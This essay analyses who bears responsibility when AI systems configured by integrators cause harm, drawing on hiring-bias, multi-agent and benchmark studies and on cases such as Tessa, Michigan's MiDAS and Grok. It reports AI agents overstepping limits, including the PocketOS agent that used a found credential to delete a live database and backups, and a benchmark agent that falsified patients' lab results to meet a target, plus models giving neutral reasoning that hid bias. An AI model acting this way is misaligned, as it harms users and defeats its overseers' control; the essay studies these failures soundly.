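Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran an experiment much closer to the CV-ranking tool. They gave models real CVs, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models showed little bias. Karvonen and Marks then added ordinary details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its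 culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. In their written reasoning, the models gave neutral justifications that did not reveal the bias.

Anyone who thinks about parental leave would find the line about unbroken employment suspicious, but a consultant could carefully read a prompt that mentions a company's location and find nothing wrong with it. Testing an early, simplified version would not reveal the problem either, because that version passes. The top-10% instruction also suggests that writing the employer's limit of twenty names into the prompt, instead of applying it to the finished scores, might change the scores.

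Karvonen and Marks removed most of the bias by locating the patterns in the models' internal activity associated with race and gender and shifting them to a neutral midpoint. This typically reduced the gap to under 1%. An integrator can do this only if it has access to the model's internals. With a closed model, only the developer has that access, which is a reason to give the developer some responsibility for fixing the bias.

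Integrators often have a simpler remedy, though. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that all five models in a test with Japanese CVs favoured women. A fairness instruction failed to correct this, but deleting candidates' names removed nearly all of the effect. The bias came from the models, and yet an integrator could have prevented most of it by not sending the names. (Deleting names is not always enough, because Karvonen and Marks found that models also reacted to colleges that hint at a candidate's race.)

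### The same model in a different arrangement

Integrators also decide how several AI agents divide a job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Anthropic's models to build a tool that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the tool had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

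The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the tool caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the drop was about one point. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole tool on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written safety specification. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

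A developer that tests its model as a single agent would not discover this problem, but the integrator who designs the team could. The developer could not give a simple warning either, because Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest, about three points, when the same kind of team built a news recommender. All the models were Anthropic's, so the size of the effect in other companies' models is unknown. An Anthropic programme also supported the work.

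Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested ten models from seven companies in five simulated office workflows. In one workflow, an agent with access to confidential records answered questions that another agent passed on. Restricted information reached people not entitled to it in 70 of 90 runs, and this happened at least once with every model. The agent could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did. The researchers then changed the workflow so that each question came with the requester's permissions. No restricted information leaked in 20 new runs, and the agents still did their work.

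The integrator who left out a permission check is the obvious party to blame when ten models fail in the same way and adding the check fixes the problem. The researchers retested the fix with only one set of models, so it might work less well with others. The choice of model also made a large difference, with leaks in 11% to 100% of runs before the fix. Another workflow, which assigned contracts to reviewers, bypassed the reviewer who had the necessary policy documents in 17% of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and 92% with Mistral Large 3.

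### The same instructions with a different model

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) kept the instructions, files and tools fixed and changed the model. Their 40 scenarios put an agent under pressure to meet a target that conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one scenario, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 people in the database qualified. An agent running MiniMax M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

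Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Other AI models scored the runs, and no human checked the scores. The rate was higher in some newer models, rising from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20 and from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5.

This is the best evidence for giving the developer a share of the fault. If an update makes a system falsify records and nobody has changed its configuration, the integrator did not cause the change. But the integrator may have recommended the model, and someone at the deployer set the target. Li and colleagues also ran each scenario with two wordings, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only described it as important. In 80 of 473 matched pairs, or 17%, one wording led to a violation and the other did not. A consultant who writes "we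 must ensure" in a system prompt therefore takes a risk that depends partly on the model.

### Why the experiments do not give a percentage

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the harness, the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools, produced 7.8 times as much variance in success on coding tasks as changing the model. This is not a general ratio, because it depends on which models and harnesses the researchers picked, and three similar models will vary little in any harness. It is also based on success at coding, not on harm. Scores also vary by chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test by up to 0.267, while repeating another model's test with nothing changed moved its score by 0.133.

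Suppose the developer of the model behind the CV-ranking tool releases an update, and the employer tests the old and new versions on the CVs of 100 well-qualified parents returning from leave. The table gives invented figures for how many of them lose their place on the shortlist.

| | Without the line about unbroken employment | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 5 |
| New model | 4 | 40 |

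Three more parents lose their interviews with the line alone, two more with the update alone, and 38 more with both, so 33 of the lost interviews result from the combination. There is no arithmetic way to assign those 33 to the consultancy or the developer. A court would have to ask who could have foreseen and prevented the combination. The consultancy would be more at fault if it was on a retainer and skipped the retest. The developer would be more at fault if it knew that the new model followed such instructions more strictly and told nobody.

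### Where mock jurors put the blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the second question in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, an online experiment in which 199 people in the United States acted as jurors. An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay compensation, and the researchers wanted to know how people assign blame when they cannot blame the AI. Participants first learned that legal fault means a failure to take reasonable care that led to a foreseeable harm. Each then judged two of four invented cases, in which the victim always lost $100,000.

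- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan cloned an influencer's voice and posted recordings in which she seemed to beg for help. A scammer used one to extract money from her husband.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's added advice to fast. He had ignored the plan's warning to see a doctor.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploaded a novelist's unpublished book to an AI tool. The company trained its model on the book, and other users extracted long passages.
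- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website. It deleted a neighbour's business data from the server they shared.

The possible culprits were the victim, the person who used the AI, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. The researchers call the company the "deployer", but it had also developed the system, so it is more like OpenAI than like the employer in the CV-ranking example.

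In the first phase, participants divided the fault among all four. In the second, they learned that the AI could not legally be at fault and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the sums as they typed.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check for both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Participants did so in 97 of the 389 usable answers, most often in the manuscript and data-loss cases, where the company's product had contributed to the harm.

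How much of this blame then moved to the victim or the user depends on the comparison. In the manuscript case, three participants first gave the same answers (10% for the novelist, 40% for the company, 35% for the editor and 15% for the AI) but disagreed in the second phase.

| Second answer | Novelist | Company | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes over all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
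| Each party's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The novelist and the editor take on more, the company less | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the first row is the baseline, blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers (73%). If the second row is the baseline, it did so in 26 of 95 (27%). The second comparison leaves out two answers that had given the AI all the fault, because the other parties' shares had no proportions to preserve. The higher figure is right only if one thinks the company should answer for everything its AI does, a position that Nguyen, Xu and colleagues discuss without fully endorsing. The lower figure is better evidence that people redirect blame. Both percentages cover only the answers that blamed the AI. The same 71 and 26 answers are about 18% and 7% of all usable answers.

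In a court that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the novelist could recover at most $90,000 under the first participant's answer and $75,000 under the third's. If the editor had no money and each defendant owed only its own share, the novelist would receive $55,000 under the first answer and $30,000 under the third.

### The rule the researchers propose

The third phase tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get the victim paid. Some participants learned of rules with a sudden cut-off, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed a cut-off between the second and third phases, nine of them in the victim's favour. Among participants who learned only of gradual rules, 3 of 131 answers crossed a cut-off. Participants who explained why their answers had crossed a cut-off cited the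 facts of the case and did not mention money.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues propose that US lawmakers apply joint and several liability to those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible harm. The novelist could then collect the whole award from the AI company, even if jurors had shifted some blame to an editor who could not pay. The researchers think jurors are unlikely to abuse this rule by inventing fault for an innocent company, but their estimate supports this only loosely. When participants learned of the rule, the share of answers that made the company liable rose by 0.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5.

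The rule would not help when blame moves to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers on the broader measure. It might also not cover a consultancy, which configures a system but arguably neither deploys nor uses it.

### No integrator to blame

The participants could not blame an integrator, because none of the four cases included one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues say in a footnote that the company deploying an AI system may not have developed the model. They leave the two companies to divide responsibility by contract, since both are probably corporations that can negotiate. That is optimistic about the bargaining power of a community bank offered a vendor's standard terms. It also assumes that adding another company would only divide the corporate share of the blame. If jurors could blame the consultancy for the CV-ranking tool, they might blame the recruiters or the applicant less,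 which a contract between the companies could not bring about.

Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", from a 2019 article, suggests that the recruiters would suffer most from the consultancy's absence. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system's failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The recruiters are the visible humans in the process because they approved the shortlists, although they never saw the system prompt.

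The mock jurors' answers only partly fit this idea. On the stricter measure, blame moved to the user in 16 answers, but it also moved to the victim in 13, and the victims were not operating the AI. The users had also been careless, and participants could reasonably blame them for that, whereas Elish is concerned with operators who had little control. Results from earlier experiments that Nguyen, Xu and colleagues review are also mixed. In one, people blamed human drivers more than automated ones when both made mistakes. In another, people blamed automated drivers more, and in a third, people expected developers to pay more than users.

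An integrator could be protected by a crumple zone, where someone else takes the blame for a failure, or could be the person who takes it. If an outside consultant has left before the failure, the recruiters may take blame that belongs to the consultant. An employee who wrote the prompt is easier to find and may be blamed for a policy that the managers wanted.

### An experiment with an integrator

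Online vignettes are a weak guide to how a court would decide such a case. The participants read one paragraph of agreed facts, followed by short statements of who could have prevented the harm. In a real dispute, the applicant might never obtain the system prompt, and the companies' experts would disagree about its effect. Jurors also hear witnesses and have to reach a verdict together, while the participants worked alone. All the participants had university degrees and long experience of online studies. Many disputes settle before trial, and in much of Europe judges decide civil cases without a jury.

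A better experiment would use the CV-ranking case and randomly assign participants to three groups, each with a different list of parties to blame. The first group's list would contain the applicant, a recruiter, the employer and the model developer. The second group's list would add the consultancy that wrote the prompt. The third group's list would instead add an irrelevant firm, such as the supplier of the recruiters' computers, because people may assign a few per cent of the blame to anyone listed. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much blame the consultancy attracts for its work, and who is blamed less as a result. The scenario should say that the applicant's CV did not explain the career gap, so that participants inclined to blame the victim have a reason to do so.

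The researchers could also vary whether an outside consultant or an employee wrote the line, and whether participants see its exact words, a vague request for "reliable" candidates or no surviving prompt. These variations would require a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 36% to 26% in the share who blame the recruiter, the study would need about 335 participants in each group being compared. Some participants should hear lawyers argue for each party and then decide in groups of six, to see whether discussion changes the result.

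The experiment should also use a real model, so that the researchers know what effect the consultancy's instruction had. Some participants would learn that deleting it puts the applicant back on the shortlist. Others would learn that deleting it changes nothing, because the model penalises career gaps anyway. If both groups blamed the consultancy equally, they would be judging it for writing a bad instruction, whether or not that instruction kept the applicant off the shortlist.

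## What documented failures show about who answered

Public failures of AI systems are better evidence than experiments of who answers in practice, because the organisations involved have to decide whether to apologise, pay or fight in court, while participants in an experiment lose nothing by blaming the wrong party. The same questions apply to each case: which setting caused the harm, who chose it, who knew, who the public heard about, who paid and what changed afterwards.

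### A chatbot that changed after its trial

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot named Tessa on its website. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built it with the charity's money. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the team wrote every reply in advance because they thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that they tested this version in a six-month clinical trial before Tessa went onto the charity's website in February 2022.

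Cass, a company that makes mental-health chatbots, ran Tessa for the charity free of charge. Later in 2022 it added generative AI to all its products, including Tessa. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, described this as a systems upgrade with an "enhanced question and answer feature". Tessa could now compose replies that nobody had written or tested.

In spring 2023 the charity decided to close its telephone helpline and began promoting Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot in late May and received weight-loss advice, including a daily calorie limit. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that the charity's officials first said in a post that Maxwell's account was a lie, then deleted the post after seeing her screenshots. A psychologist reproduced the problem. The charity took Tessa offline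 on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the screenshots.

Rauws said the charity's contract covered the upgrade. Liz Thompson, the charity's chief executive, said Cass never told the charity about it and that the charity would not have approved it. The Daily Beast's *Eating Disorder Group Unaware of Chatbot's AI Upgrade Before It Went Rogue* reports that the charity believed Tessa was still running in its original form. Both accounts could be true, because a contract can allow a supplier to improve its service without requiring it to announce each change. Such a clause would help Cass in a dispute with the charity, but it wouldn't show that Cass had been careful. Cass knew whom Tessa served, and the clinical trial provided no evidence about a version that wrote its own replies.

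Earlier warnings had come in October 2022, when the charity passed on screenshots in which Tessa told the head of another eating-disorders organisation to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. The wording was quickly removed, but nobody has acknowledged writing it. Rauws said it came from Tessa's scripted replies, not from generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not designed Tessa to say it.

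Rauws also said that in early 2023 the charity reported an answer from the new feature and Cass corrected it. If so, someone at the charity had seen the feature fail months before Maxwell did. Thompson did not know which incident Rauws meant, and Rauws declined to give details, citing a user's privacy. A dated record of changes and complaints, open to both organisations, would have settled most of this.

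Tessa's original design may also have been less closed than its makers thought. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it included a "proprietary AI algorithm". When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, the chatbot encouraged them to keep recognising their great qualities. The clinical team may therefore have had its own reasons to watch Tessa closely. But misreading a distressed message is a different failure from composing a weight-loss plan, and the upgrade is the more likely cause of the weight-loss plan.

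The charity and Cass both apologised. The AI Incident Database's *Cass* entry lists the company as both developer and deployer, although the charity had offered Tessa to the public and had to explain it first. News reports mention no compensation. Cass had charged nothing, so there was no fee to refund, and people who had followed Tessa's advice had no contract with Cass. Thompson told the Wall Street Journal that the charity was not giving up on technology.

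### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud by benefit claimants. The system compared claimants' records with wages reported by employers. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If the claimant didn't reply, the system recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even when the claimant indicated that any mistake was unintentional.

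Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out these steps in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* and called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules known as logic trees, so nobody could blame a model's unpredictable behaviour. The case therefore tests who answers for configuration alone.

One setting, income spreading, created mismatches from honest records. In a later appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (published on FindLaw), a dissenting judge gave the example of a woman who receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 from a new job in March. The system divided the $1,300 by the 13 weeks of the quarter and treated her as having earned $100 every week, even in January when she had no job, which made her benefits look improper.

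Penalties were two to four times the supposed overpayment. The agency charged one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. It could collect such debts by seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages. Some claimants learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline.

News reports, such as Michigan Public (2022), usually say that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The state's own figures, from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover fraud cases involving 49,910 people. The table shows the cases that claimants had not appealed, with the numbers of reversals calculated from the state's percentages.

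| How the agency decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Reversals, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The more familiar error rate of 93% comes from the state's auditor general, who examined about 22,000 findings, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The two reviews covered different sets of cases. The state said that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. They may have owed a repayment, but not a fraud penalty.

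Human review was not a reliable safeguard. Investigators took part in the cases in the second row, and the state still reversed 44% of the findings. Staff who decided cases by hand used the same logic trees as the computer, so they could repeat its mistakes. The lower rate suggests that the investigators' involvement helped, although the cases sent to them may have contained more real fraud.

### What each contractor did

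Two outside firms did much of the work. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, helped write the request for bids and then managed the project. FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its existing product for the agency and configure "almost all aspects" of the system. The table draws on the December 2020 ruling and on the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued in March 2021.

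| Setting | The contractors' part | The agency's part |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding cases without staff | CSG helped write the request for bids, which required this. Its separate advice on fraud was that an examiner should review the computer's recommendations. FAST built the system. | Chose full automation |
| Treating silence as fraud | CSG advised stressing that agency policy allowed this. FAST coded the rule. | Supplied the logic trees and controlled them |
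| Income spreading | CSG recommended it for cases in which neither employer nor claimant gave usable figures. | Adopted it |
| Wording of the questionnaire | CSG advised making the accusation clearer. FAST agreed to develop the templates, and witnesses disagreed about whether its staff helped with the wording. | Approved a form that did not warn people what silence would mean |

SAS, an analytics company, was the third contractor in the lawsuit that followed, but it was no longer a defendant by December 2020.

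CSG's record is mixed, which its job title alone would not show. The agency ignored CSG's good advice on the questionnaire but followed its bad advice on income spreading. Agency staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. This reluctance had been protecting claimants, but CSG also urged the agency to reverse that culture.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. The evidence did not establish whether the recommendation reached Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director six months after the launch, or her predecessor. Moffett-Massey testified that she was unaware of problems with the system. She turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her there were too many, but defended their legality when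 federal officials objected the following month.

### Adviser and builder in court

In March 2017 Cahoo and other claimants sued the three contractors and 19 agency employees in federal court. They relied on Section 1983, a civil-rights statute that applies to people who use state authority to violate someone's constitutional rights. Their surviving claim was that the defendants had taken their property without proper notice or a hearing. A consultancy working for a private employer would not normally face such a claim.

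CSG argued that it had only advised and the agency had made the decisions. Lawson replied that the agency had hired CSG for its expertise, so it would naturally follow CSG's recommendations. This is close to Thompson's view that an adviser's responsibility depends on influence, not on who signs the final decision.

FAST said it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. Lawson held that this defence protects people who rely on the law as it stands, but state law already required the agency to have designated representatives examine claims. FAST had also promised a system that complied with state and federal law. Its argument that MiDAS was not a "person" who could be sued failed too, and Lawson quoted an appeals court's answer, "MiDAS did not create itself." FAST therefore could not use the computer as a scapegoat, which is one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability.

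The ruling meant only that a jury could hear the claims. It was less favourable to CSG, the adviser, than to FAST, the builder. Lawson found FAST's arguments on causation more compelling because FAST may have had little control over the policies it coded. A firm that writes no code can therefore be more exposed to liability than the firm that writes all of it. The rule in Spearin's case supports the same conclusion, although it governs only disputes between contractor and client.

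### What the appeals and settlements left

The officials did better on appeal than in the district court, but in 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, still allowed the due-process claim against them to continue. In December 2020 Lawson refused to let the case proceed as a class action on behalf of everyone affected. In March 2021 he dismissed three of the officials, leaving Moffett-Massey and Geskey.

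In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit gave the two officials qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established. Only four claimants remained by then. The agency had sent each of them notices explaining how to appeal, months or years before they lost any money, and no earlier case clearly made that procedure unlawful. The claimants said they had not received the notices, and some had come back as undeliverable. But no evidence linked the two officials to how the agency delivered them. The judges did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, and agreed that the program was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy". One judge dissented and would have let a jury decide.

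Private companies can't claim qualified immunity, so FAST and CSG remained defendants after the officials who approved the forms had left the case. The lawsuit settled before reaching a jury. The four claimants accepted $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, and dropped the suit in January 2024, according to Muyskens's *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (2024). Lawyers for each company said their client would have won at trial, and FAST's lawyers added that the claimants had conceded FAST was not responsible for the harm. The total does not show how much each company or its insurer paid.

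The state paid far more. It had already begun refunding $20.8 million after its 2017 review, but it resisted also paying damages. In a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek money for the violation of their rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

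Most of the people accused received nothing from that settlement. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 of them filed claims. The settlement averages about $6,200 per claimant before legal fees.

The contractors' $180,000 settlement was small largely because the court had refused a class action, so its size is little guide to how much of the fault was theirs. It covered only four people, at an average of $45,000 each, which is about seven times the average in the state's settlement. Michigan had paid FAST more than $51 million since 2011, according to a figure relayed by the Sugar Law Center's *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now, he's struggling to fix it*. (The centre represented claimants against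 the contractors.) Even if FAST had paid the whole settlement, it would have cost 0.4% of that revenue.

The agency made more changes than the contractors are known to have made. In a 2017 settlement of another lawsuit, it agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. It also promised clearer forms and no collection while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

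### Grok and the employee who changed the prompt

In Michigan, the lawyers needed years of testimony to establish who had chosen each setting. When the AI company xAI's chatbot Grok misbehaved on the social network X in 2025, xAI could not blame an outside firm, because it had trained, configured and run the model itself. It still had to explain which of its own people had changed the instructions.

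In February users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI and had made the change without asking. In May Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation, bypassing its review process. It did not name the person, but promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require review of every change and monitor the answers around the clock.

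A worse failure came in July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. According to xAI, an update had accidentally added old instructions to the prompt, including one to be unafraid of offending people who were "politically correct". xAI said the instructions were active for about 16 hours. Its engineers found the harmful lines by testing the instructions separately, which they could do because xAI had both the prompt and the model.

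The explanations came from the company, which had an interest in treating each episode as a slip. In February it blamed a new employee, although letting one person change a public chatbot's instructions is a management failure. In July it apologised for the update without singling anyone out. Published prompts are useful evidence only if they contain everything the model receives. Publishing them did not prevent the July failure, because the harmful lines entered through a separate piece of software.

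No compensation was reported for any of the three episodes. Offensive posts harm many people slightly, and that harm is hard to value in money. The main penalty was therefore public embarrassment, which led to quick corrections.

### A coding agent with too much access

PocketOS, a small car-rental software company, had a different kind of configuration failure in April 2026. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit an access problem during routine work in a test environment. The agent found a credential elsewhere in the company's files and used it to delete the live database. The deletion took about nine seconds, required no confirmation, and also wiped out the backups.

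PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards produced a written list of those it had broken. Headlines called it a rogue AI, but Brinsa, a consultant who writes on AI governance, attributes the failure to the agent's credential, which allowed an action that the rules prohibited. Even if a model fails to follow an instruction, it can't use a permission it doesn't have.

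Several parties could have prevented the loss. PocketOS could have kept the credential out of the agent's reach and stored its backups separately. The cloud provider could have required a second confirmation. Cursor and Anthropic supplied an agent that did not follow its instructions, and experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the choice of model affects how often this happens. An outside consultant hired to set up the agent would have had most control over the credential and the backups, and almost none over the model.

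In September 2026, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the description of AI agents as rogue, arguing that audit trails have shown such systems doing what someone told them to do. PocketOS is a partial counterexample because its agent broke the written rules it was given, but Ferguson's wider point still holds because people chose the agent's access. His remarks are not law. The agent's confession did not compensate anyone, and Brinsa reports no payment by Cursor, Anthropic or the cloud provider.

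### A refund to the client

A claim is much easier when the client is the injured party, as Deloitte's work for the Australian government in 2025 shows. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

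Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected report, which disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI model to prepare it. The department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. The department did not have to sue anyone. It knew who had written the report, had a contract with that firm and could point to each error in the text.

Deloitte used the AI in its own work and delivered only the text, so this was not a failure of a configured system. If it had set up a tool that wrongly penalised jobseekers, the department could still have asked for its money back, but the jobseekers would have been in the position of the Michigan claimants. Even the department got only a partial refund, which depended on an outsider checking the footnotes.

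### Integrators as defendants in recent cases

People have started to sue suppliers over AI tools configured for clients. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, a customer who phoned a Domino's restaurant sued the company whose voice assistant took her order, alleging that it recorded the call without her consent. In August 2025 a federal court in California let claims under the state's wiretapping law continue, because the supplier could allegedly use the recordings to improve its own products and so was more than the restaurant's tool.

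ConverseNow's legal exposure came from its own use of the data, not from a careless setting, and the ruling did not decide whether it had broken the law. Mobley v. Workday also concerns a vendor that allegedly kept taking part in its clients' decisions. Neither case involves a consultancy that configured a system, handed it over and left. Suppliers seem easier to sue when they stay involved, which is awkward because it is useful for a consultancy to stay and monitor a system.

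### The answers side by side

| Question | Tessa | Michigan | Grok | PocketOS | Deloitte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the harm? | Generative replies added to a scripted chatbot | Automatic fraud findings, income spreading and unclear forms | Changes to the system prompt | Access to a powerful credential, with no confirmation step | Unchecked errors in a report prepared partly with AI |
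| Who chose it? | Cass | The agency, partly on CSG's advice; FAST built it | xAI staff | PocketOS and its cloud provider | Deloitte |
| Who knew? | Cass knew of the upgrade; the charity denies knowing | Geskey had objected; CSG monitored the system | Disputed or unknown within xAI | Nobody is known to have noticed the danger | Deloitte knew it had used AI |
| Who was publicly named? | The charity first, then Cass | The agency, its officials and the contractors | xAI; in February, an unnamed employee | The AI agent, PocketOS and Cursor | Deloitte |
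| Who paid? | No payment reported | The state, over $40 million; the contractors' side, $180,000 | No payment reported | No payment reported | Deloitte, part of its fee |
| What changed? | The charity withdrew Tessa | The agency stopped automatic findings; the state changed its law | xAI published prompts and promised tighter review | Not reported | Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed the AI |

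The Michigan and Tessa cases and the rulings against Air Canada and Google support the prediction that the organisation facing the public answers first. They do not show that the firm behind the system then answers to that organisation. No public record shows Michigan recovering its $20 million from FAST or CSG, or the charity recovering anything from Cass. The Michigan contractors paid only after claimants found a statute that let them sue the contractors directly, and it took almost seven years.

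How quickly a system was corrected depended more on who noticed the harm than on who was at fault. A screenshot could show Tessa's faults, and Grok's were public as soon as it posted them. A Michigan claimant saw only their own accusation and could not know that thousands of others had received the same one, and automatic findings continued for almost two years. A CV-ranking tool resembles the Michigan system because each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection.

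These cases cannot show how often integrators cause harm or escape the consequences. They are few, and known only because a user took screenshots, an academic checked references or lawyers obtained internal documents. They would not include a consultancy that quietly fixed a client's tool at its own expense, or one whose mistake nobody found. Private settlements and insurance payments could also have gone unreported, so "no payment reported" does not mean that nobody paid.
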